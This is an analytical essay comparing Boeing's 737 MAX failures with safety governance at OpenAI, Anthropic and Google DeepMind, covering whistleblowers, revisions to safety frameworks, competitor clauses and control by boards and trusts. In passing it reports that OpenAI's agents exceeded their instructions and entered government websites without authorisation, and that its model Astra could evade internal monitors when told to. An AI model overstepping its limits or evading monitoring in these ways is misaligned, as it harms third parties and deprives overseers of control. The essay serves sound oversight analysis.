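OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra computing. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept the largest planned run on hold after that. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. Some sceptics online suggested that a safety pause would also be a convenient excuse for a disappointing training run, since outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

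In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two employees had received the opposite answer, which suggests that staff warnings carried more weight after the break-in than before, at least while the company was under close public scrutiny.

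There is less evidence that OpenAI has examined its own decisions. The *New York Times* was the first to report the two employees' emails, a month after OpenAI published its account of the incident. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, credits the company with some good practical steps but finds "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. If it publishes that review, including what executives knew and how they answered their staff, the case that it is learning will be much stronger.

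### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, reported the dismissals on 1 October. The dispute became public a week later, when the three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, quotes a company statement saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI later said that each researcher had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation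 group.

The researchers describe the reasons differently. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face case, said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) collects these accounts from the researchers' posts.

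If OpenAI is right, these were justified management decisions. Any company needs to protect confidential information, and one that lets outside investigators read its records has to trust the staff who deal with them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI retaliated against them for doing work it had assigned. The public evidence does not show which account is correct, and OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, perhaps to protect that information or their privacy. Someone with access to the personnel files could check whether the company has treated similar breaches by other employees the same way.

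The dismissals could affect later findings, although they are not evidence of a reversed burden of proof or of an incident explained away. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the firings will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. In Boeing's 2016 survey, unit members reported a similar worry about speaking up. OpenAI says it does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include continuing to work with outside researchers. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong may find it hard to judge what they can safely say to METR.

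### What protection whistleblowers have

California's frontier AI law has protected some of these employees since January 2026. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

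The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who emails a warning that a test is poorly monitored might not be protected unless they reasonably believed that the company was breaking its published framework, and therefore the law.

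Protection also depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so employees who take concerns to them cannot count on this protection. California's general employment law covers workers at any company who report suspected violations of the law to the government or a supervisor, but much of what worries AI safety staff is legal.

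The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies nationwide. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. It dropped those terms after the press reported them.

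California's whistleblower rules apply when a developer punishes or silences someone over a report. They include no equivalent of the aviation rule against interference, so they do not prohibit a manager from persuading an evaluator to soften a finding before anyone reports it.

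## Safety standards that the developer can change

A safety finding can lose its value if the product changes after someone classifies its hazards, or if the standard changes so that the product still passes. The 737 MAX is an example of a changed product. Boeing gave MCAS more power without updating the hazard assessment, while the limits that the assessment had to meet stayed the same. The standard would have changed if the FAA had relaxed the limit for hazardous failures from one in ten million flight hours to one in a million so that the stronger MCAS could pass.

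A change to a safety standard is harder to judge than a change to a product, which needs a new assessment. The new standard may be better than the old one, so it matters who changed it and why.

Voluntary AI frameworks let a single company make both kinds of change. Under its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), OpenAI tests every new frontier model, but it tests an incremental update only if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. Someone therefore has to suspect the increase before the company runs the tests that would measure it. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the chief executive or a delegate, decides unclear cases. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or delegate makes the final decision. One person can therefore decide both whether to release a model and whether to change the threshold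 it has to meet.

### The revisions since 2023

| Date | Framework | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First framework, with a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (beta) | Four risk categories; no release of a model rated above "medium" after safeguards | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1 | Thresholds for autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research | |
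| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Specific safeguards tied to each threshold | Up to six months between tests instead of three; no promise to define the next safety level in advance |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Recommended security levels; an approach to deceptive models | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A further weapons threshold; separate thresholds for two levels of AI research ability | |
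| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | AI self-improvement as a category of its own; safeguards against misaligned models | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological risks moved to a research list; competitor clause added |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews of some large internal deployments | |
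| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review | Promise to hold back models unilaterally |

OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed its release rule less than press reports of a loosening suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. But under the 2023 rule, OpenAI rated a model's risk after safeguards, whereas under the 2025 rule it rates the model's capability before safeguards and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A very capable model with strong protections could pass under either rule.

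OpenAI no longer requires its safeguards to achieve a fixed score. Its Safety Advisory Group instead judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the new version clearly better but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment.

OpenAI gave separate reasons for the risks it removed or downgraded. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed societal solutions, and that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. OpenAI has since included risk tiers for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with the law.

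Anthropic's third-level security standard sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a short revision, narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The policy's summary gives only a general reason for the update, the lessons of the past year. Of all the revisions, this one looks most like a standard changed so that a product could pass, though Anthropic may also have concluded that the old wording required something no company could yet do.

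In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the central promise of its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone.

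In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged that honesty about these constraints was better than keeping commitments Anthropic would not follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and pointed out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

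Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added risks and procedures. The company attributed them to lessons from using earlier versions and to work with outside experts.

### If a competitor releases without safeguards

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it is.

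These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its standards to those of the least careful company, but let it go most of the way. The first condition is also weaker than it sounds, because if ten developers each release a model that adds little to the danger the other nine have created, each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

OpenAI's standard can also weaken without those conditions being met. Its biological threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so the threshold does not rise as rival models improve. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards on rivals' models. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, even if OpenAI does not invoke the competitor clause or announce anything.

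The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI was applying the 2025 framework's thresholds in September 2026, and in its announcements that summer it described a revision as future work.

Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it might loosen its safety restrictions. In 2023 it envisaged doing so only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly. From October 2024 it could do so if any frontier developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

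The 2026 version dropped both that arrangement and the promise it qualified. *Time* reported that Anthropic now commits to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company that is level with its rivals, or thinks it is, would not have to delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

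Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This statement is less specific than OpenAI's clause and sets no conditions.

### What OpenAI's 2025 framework requires

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how much the framework requires anyone to do. They borrowed a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour. A speed bump and a locked gate both discourage driving, but a driver can get past the speed bump. The researchers sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. They applied this method to three decision-makers: the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and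 the board's safety committee.

Coggins and colleagues also compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk that MIT researchers had compiled from the literature. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more. It only allows evaluation in the other 18, and demands it in none of the 24. The chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but Coggins and colleagues also count this as a request rather than a demand.

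The headline result follows partly from the method. The researchers emphasise that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but no document can physically stop a chief executive, and by that standard many binding contracts would require nothing either. Their finding that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capability is also too strong. It rests on OpenAI's deletion of the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. They also cite a May 2024 announcement to describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as co-leading the board's safety committee, but he left the committee that September.

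Coggins and colleagues map who can overrule whom at OpenAI and find that every check on the chief executive is internal. This is more useful than their finding that the framework covers few risks, because the framework is meant for the most severe harms and OpenAI evaluates others elsewhere. They also object, with good reason, that OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, since a capability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to measure it. They studied only this framework and left out the surrounding law, which California's statute has since changed.

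In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, Astra, was good enough at hacking to reach the Critical threshold in the company's framework. For such a model, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

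On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while other work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient. The company released the model two days later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

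None of this clearly broke the framework. OpenAI had said it expected to make an update but had not promised one, and it can argue that it specified the necessary safeguards in August. The episode is also evidence that a document that requires nothing can still affect what a company does, since OpenAI cited the framework when it delayed parts of a commercially important model.

OpenAI wrote the threshold. It also found that Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and approved them, all within four weeks. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, but did not say what figure would have been too low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told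 it to try. An outside body with a fixed standard might also have approved Astra, but readers would have known what the model had to achieve.

### Learning or erosion?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test in which revisions suggest learning if they follow new safety information and erosion if they follow competitors' moves. They also expect a company that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds, whereas eroding standards would become more permissive in wording and their competitor clauses more entrenched. They designed the test for a large set of revisions and have not run it. Applying it to two of the revisions shows the difficulties.

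OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025. Three months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download and that was close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. OpenAI released o3, its next major model, the day after it published the revision. This timing suggests that competition was eroding its safety standards, but OpenAI had also found that reasoning models could gain new capabilities with less training, so it would be releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It had also decided that its old way of checking safeguards, by running the capability tests again on the protected model, was "flawed".

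The dates don't show whether OpenAI revised its rules because of what it had learned or because of pressure from rivals, since the events behind both explanations came before the revision. Among the individual changes, the new method for judging safeguards and the attention to misaligned models seem to reflect learning, while the competitor clause is by definition a response to competitors. OpenAI didn't need the revision to release o3, which it rated below High in every category. The record therefore gives little support to the suspicion that OpenAI rewrote the rules to release that model, but it doesn't show how much pressure from rivals shaped the rules for later models.

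In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold models back. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By the test, this change counts as erosion. The new risk reports and external review look more like learning, because they respond to problems that Anthropic had found in using the policy.

Anthropic could object that it had learned something about competitors. The early policies were partly a bet that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 Anthropic could see that the bet had not worked out as it hoped. A sensible company might act on that information. The result still counts as erosion under the test, and the distinction may not matter much to the public, because a promise that weakens under competition protects people least when competition is strongest.

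The clearest example of learning is a change in OpenAI's monitoring that is not yet in any framework. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest. After the Hugging Face break-in, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and Astra's test results as the reasons, and promises to revise the framework accordingly. The new rules are stricter, costly and tied to a specific failure, but a study that compared only successive framework texts would miss them.

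The evidence across the whole series is mixed. Developers have added thresholds, covered more internal uses of their models and published more about their decisions. Over the same years, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competitors' behaviour a larger role in their policies, the pattern of erosion that Barkett and colleagues predict. The public record shows what changed and what reasons the companies gave. To find out which reasons led to the changes, an investigator would need to see the drafts and learn which changes safety staff opposed and when executives first asked for them.

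### Amending rules in public

Developers reply that the first thresholds were guesses, written before anyone had much experience testing for catastrophic risks, and that making them permanent would preserve the mistakes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, explains that one aim was to create a "forcing function". If a company said it could not safely train a more capable model without certain protections, its staff would have an urgent reason to build them. That works only if the protections are achievable and the threshold marks a real danger. A badly chosen threshold can stop harmless work or make safety staff focus on the wrong problem. Anthropic's early rule of testing every three months, for instance, risked rushed tests.

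Aviation offers some support for letting developers change their own standards, because a rule that is hard to amend can also be dangerous. The 1968 guidance behind Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions remained in place for decades after cockpits had changed.

The FAA does amend its rules, but it has to do so publicly. It normally publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites public comment, and responds to significant comments before publishing the final version. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. An applicant for a new type certificate generally has to meet the standards in force on the date it applied, so neither the company nor the agency can quietly substitute an easier one when a test goes badly. The FAA and Boeing still negotiated many details of the MAX's certification in private. A rule can also take years, during which an AI developer may release several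 generations of models.

Companies can also ask the FAA for an exemption, which is the closest aviation comes to changing the standard for one product. In 2023 Boeing sought one for the 737 MAX 7, the smallest version of the MAX. If pilots left its engine anti-icing system on too long in dry air, the engine's casing could overheat and pieces of it might break off. Boeing wanted the FAA to certify the aircraft with instructions to pilots to switch the system off, while Boeing designed a permanent fix. The request was public. A pilots' union and a US senator objected to it, and Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, outsiders had no comparable chance to object before the company applied the narrower standard to a new model.

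## Boeing's turn to financial goals and mission drift at AI developers

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's working priorities gradually shift away from its stated purpose. A company can keep its safety rules unchanged and still come to care less about them. Mission drift differs from the normalisation of deviance because an organisation can drift without breaching any norm.

What a company says about its values is poor evidence either way. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes this point about Boeing, whose chief executive tried to repair the company's culture in early 2025 with a list of five new values. Hopkins (2025), in *What’s wrong with Boeing’s approach to culture change*, argues that culture follows from structure and rewards, such as whom the quality staff answer to and what the company pays people for. On that view, someone looking for drift should check for four kinds of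 change:

- **Incentives:** what earns people a bonus or a promotion.
- **Control:** who can appoint and dismiss the people in charge.
- **Spending:** where the money goes, and how much of it goes to safety.
- **Decisions:** what the company does when safety costs money or time.

Changed decisions are the best evidence, because the other three can change without making anything less safe. If a developer's safety staff grows from 50 to 100 while its workforce grows from 500 to 5,000, the share of employees working on safety falls from 10% to 2%. But most of the new employees may be selling software. The fall is good evidence of drift only if, for example, the developer skipped a test because it had too few people to run it.

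### Boeing after 1997

In August 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its main American rival, which was in financial trouble. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) describes Boeing as a company that had put engineering first and McDonnell Douglas as one that had emphasised financial results. Phil Condit remained Boeing's chief executive, but Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president, and another McDonnell Douglas executive became chief financial officer. Stonecipher was chief executive from 2003 to 2005. He said, "When people say I changed the culture of Boeing, that was the intent," and explained that he wanted the company run like a business.

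In 2001 Condit moved the headquarters from Seattle, where Boeing designed its airliners, to Chicago. He said that a head office close to a main business was "inevitably drawn into day-to-day business operations". An engineer later said the drawback of the move was that it was harder to share a doubt with a distant manager than with a fellow engineer nearby.

The journalist Peter Robison tells this as a story of decline in *Flying Blind* (2021), excerpted by the broadcaster WTTW. He writes that McDonnell Douglas managers brought their penny-pinching with them and copied General Electric's methods. By his account, a federal mediator who handled a later engineers' strike at Boeing privately described the merger as "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts. Hopkins (2025), in *Boeing, the 737 MAX Crisis and Aviation Safety*, also traces the crashes to a shift from passenger safety to shareholder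 returns. He contrasts inherent safety, in which engineers remove a hazard, with adding a safety device to a design, which is what MCAS was.

Boeing had largely avoided share buybacks before the merger but made them central to its strategy within a year, according to Fortune. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which pays cash to the sellers and tends to raise the price of the remaining shares. An American Prospect article highly critical of the practice counts $43.1 billion of buybacks from the start of 2013 to March 2019, rising from $2.8 billion in 2013 to $9.2 billion in 2017. Boeing also paid $17.4 billion in dividends, bringing the total to nearly one and a half times its profits for the period.

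Executives had personal reasons to favour this. From 2014 Boeing tied a significant part of their long-term pay to how its shareholder return compared with that of 24 other companies. Dennis Muilenburg, who became chief executive in 2015, received $95.9 million over the next four years. About half came from shares and options, and another third from bonuses based on profit and other financial measures. He had received about two-thirds of the money by the end of 2017, before either MAX crashed, although in theory an executive paid in shares also loses money when the company's aircraft crash.

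### Which of these changes led to MCAS?

The timing of Boeing's share buybacks weakens the claim that they kept the company from building a safer aircraft. Boeing chose the MAX in August 2011, but it had stopped buying back shares in 2009 and did not start again until 2013. The American Prospect notes that an entirely new model would have cost an estimated $7 billion more than the MAX, roughly a year's buybacks, but leaves open whether the buybacks displaced a new model. Managers may have wanted to keep cash free for later payouts, but nobody has shown that they did.

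Time pressure better explains why Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Larcker and Tayan estimate that developing and certifying a new aircraft takes five to nine years, compared with three to five for a modified one. Airbus was already taking orders for the A320neo, and in July 2011 American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Airbus had also put new engines on an existing model, so that choice alone is not a sign of drift. But the 737 sat too low for the larger engines to fit in the old position.

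Some links between commercial goals and MCAS are well documented. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried about certification and training when they decided how to describe the system. Southwest's contract put a price on simulator training. One engineer recalled pressure "to look at any changes to the MAX as minor changes". This evidence shows how commercial goals affected what the FAA and pilots learned about MCAS, whatever role the merger played.

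The Boeing engineers who designed the MAX reported to the heads of their business units, not to the chief project engineer, who signed off on major decisions. He testified that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. This links the company's structure directly to the fatal design, but Larcker and Tayan do not say whether the merger produced that structure.

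The remaining links are inferences. None of these accounts cites a document in which an executive justified a decision about MCAS by the share price, a buyback or a bonus. Engineers in Seattle would plausibly have raised MCAS's reliance on a single sensor with executives if those executives had worked nearby, but the engineers who worried about it did not get a proper answer even within the programme. Boeing also gave MCAS more power in March 2016, when its chief executive was an engineer by training.

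Boeing also had such problems before 1997. In 1985 a Japan Air Lines 747 crashed, killing 520 people, because Boeing technicians had repaired it incorrectly seven years earlier. In the 1990s Boeing and accident investigators argued for years over whether a rudder fault had brought down two 737s. Congress's audit office criticised the FAA's reliance on manufacturers' staff in 1993. The earlier company was therefore a less perfect standard than Robison's account suggests, though these cases do not show that Boeing stayed as careful as it had been.

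Culture is also easy to blame after a disaster. If Boeing had connected MCAS to both sensors, people might now cite the same merger, cost-cutting and distant headquarters as examples of good management. There is strong evidence that commercial goals shaped MCAS, but much weaker evidence that the merger created those goals or that Boeing would have resisted them without it.

### OpenAI's change of control

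OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

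The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has formal control of the company. Under terms that California's attorney general obtained, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Under an earlier proposal, the non-profit would mainly have given away money.

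But nearly the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the agreement. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement.

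Caution could also cost the foundation a lot of money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its shares alone at about $140 billion at the end of 2025. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $14 billion that it could otherwise spend on its charitable work, so its directors could sincerely believe that releasing the model served the mission.

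The foundation could reduce this conflict by selling its stake. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the foundation keep control of the board even if it sells. Bracy thinks this raises questions for the SEC, but it could help safety, because a foundation without shares would lose nothing directly when it stopped a release. OpenAI's outside investors would still lose, and Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that the company filed in June to sell shares to the public.

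OpenAI's stated mission has changed less than its structure. In its tax filings, the non-profit used to describe its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by financial return. Its filing for 2024 dropped both phrases and described the aim as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed the removal of "safely", but it is weak evidence of a change in priorities because OpenAI's charter had used much the same wording since 2018. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, because the new structure puts no limit on investors' returns.

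#### Closing safety teams

The clearest broken promise about resources is OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set up the team that month to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and closed it in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

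OpenAI later closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded one that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more advanced AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded one that worked on explaining the company's mission. It moved many of the staff to other teams, so their work did not necessarily end. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may even influence it more than a separate group would. But a separate group has its own budget and a head who can complain when the budget does not arrive, as Leike did.

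OpenAI's more recent decisions point the other way. After the Hugging Face break-in, it accepted costly extra monitoring, paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It made these decisions under intense public scrutiny, but anyone who argues that the company has simply declined still has to explain them. OpenAI has plainly changed its control and incentives in favour of investors, but its safety decisions have not moved consistently in one direction.

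### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market on 26 October 2026. It priced them at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026). It raised about $79 billion before fees, calculated from the number of shares in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Boeing was paying cash out to its shareholders, but Anthropic is still raising cash from investors, so buybacks are the wrong sign of drift to look for at Anthropic.

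Anthropic's share structure gives these investors almost no say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two unusual shares, neither of which carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, holds one with no end date and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold the other, which gives them 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose it if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

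The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders in effect choose the other three. However, the trust doesn't fully control one of its four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The report says that if the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story.

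The founders' three seats and the one that employees can decide make up four of the board's seven. This is probably why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. In late October, the trust also had a seat to fill, so directors it had chosen held three of the six occupied seats. Under the company's charter earlier that month, the chief executive could break a tie, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

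The trust has no financial stake to protect, which is an advantage over OpenAI's foundation, but it is weak on expertise and openness. In October its four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust agreement is not public. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

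It is also unclear whether the trust or the board would decide on the release of a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on such a release. A trust that can replace directors can influence a release, but replacing them may take longer than the release does.

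The best evidence of drift in Anthropic's decisions is that it dropped its promise to hold models back unilaterally, eight months before it filed. The filing is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, but companies write these documents for investors and have lawyers check them. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic's safety framework treats that ability as a severe risk, so the company has a strong commercial reason to approach one of its own thresholds.

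### Resisting pressure that Boeing's board did not

Protection from shareholders would probably not have prevented the MAX crashes, because Boeing's directors did not try to stop MCAS and seem to have asked very little about safety. Larcker and Tayan report that the board had no safety committee, did not regularly discuss safety and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. One director said, "Safety was just a given." In December 2018, less than two months after the first crash, the board raised the dividend by 20% and authorised another $20 billion of buybacks.

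The safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic address this failure more directly than any special share. The trust elected both members of Anthropic's committee, and OpenAI's committee can halt a release. But a committee can act only on the concerns that reach it, and the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in wrote to executives, much as Boeing's engineers sent their concerns to managers. A committee that can question evaluators without executives in the room would be better placed to hear such concerns than Boeing's board was.

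Special shares and public benefit corporation status both protect directors who want to accept a loss for the sake of safety. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The price was so high that directors of an ordinary corporation would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought the buyer would harm the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh that harm, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

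No share structure removes pressure from rivals or creditors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at the pace Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic will owe the money whether or not it holds a model back. Founders with complete voting control would feel this pressure as much as anyone, and perhaps more, because they could lose the company if it missed a payment.

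Employees can be another source of pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so this was not a test of a safety veto. But it showed that a board may be unable to use its powers if employees would rather leave than accept its decision. Anthropic's employees will have a financial interest in the company, through their shares, when they vote on the special seat. But many of them also joined because of the company's mission, and they might threaten to leave if executives abandoned it.

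The protection also means that outside shareholders could do little if the founders themselves drifted from the mission. Boeing's investors had somewhat more power but achieved little with it. Fortune (2024) recounts that in 2020 the advisory firm Glass Lewis urged them to vote against the company's chairman, Larry Kellner, who had led the audit committee during the MAX crisis. He was still chairman in 2024.

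After two MAX crashes killed 346 people, two public pension funds accused Boeing's directors of failing to monitor the plane's safety in the New York State Comptroller's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, calling the first crash a "red flag" that the board had ignored. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true. The directors later settled for more than $200 million.

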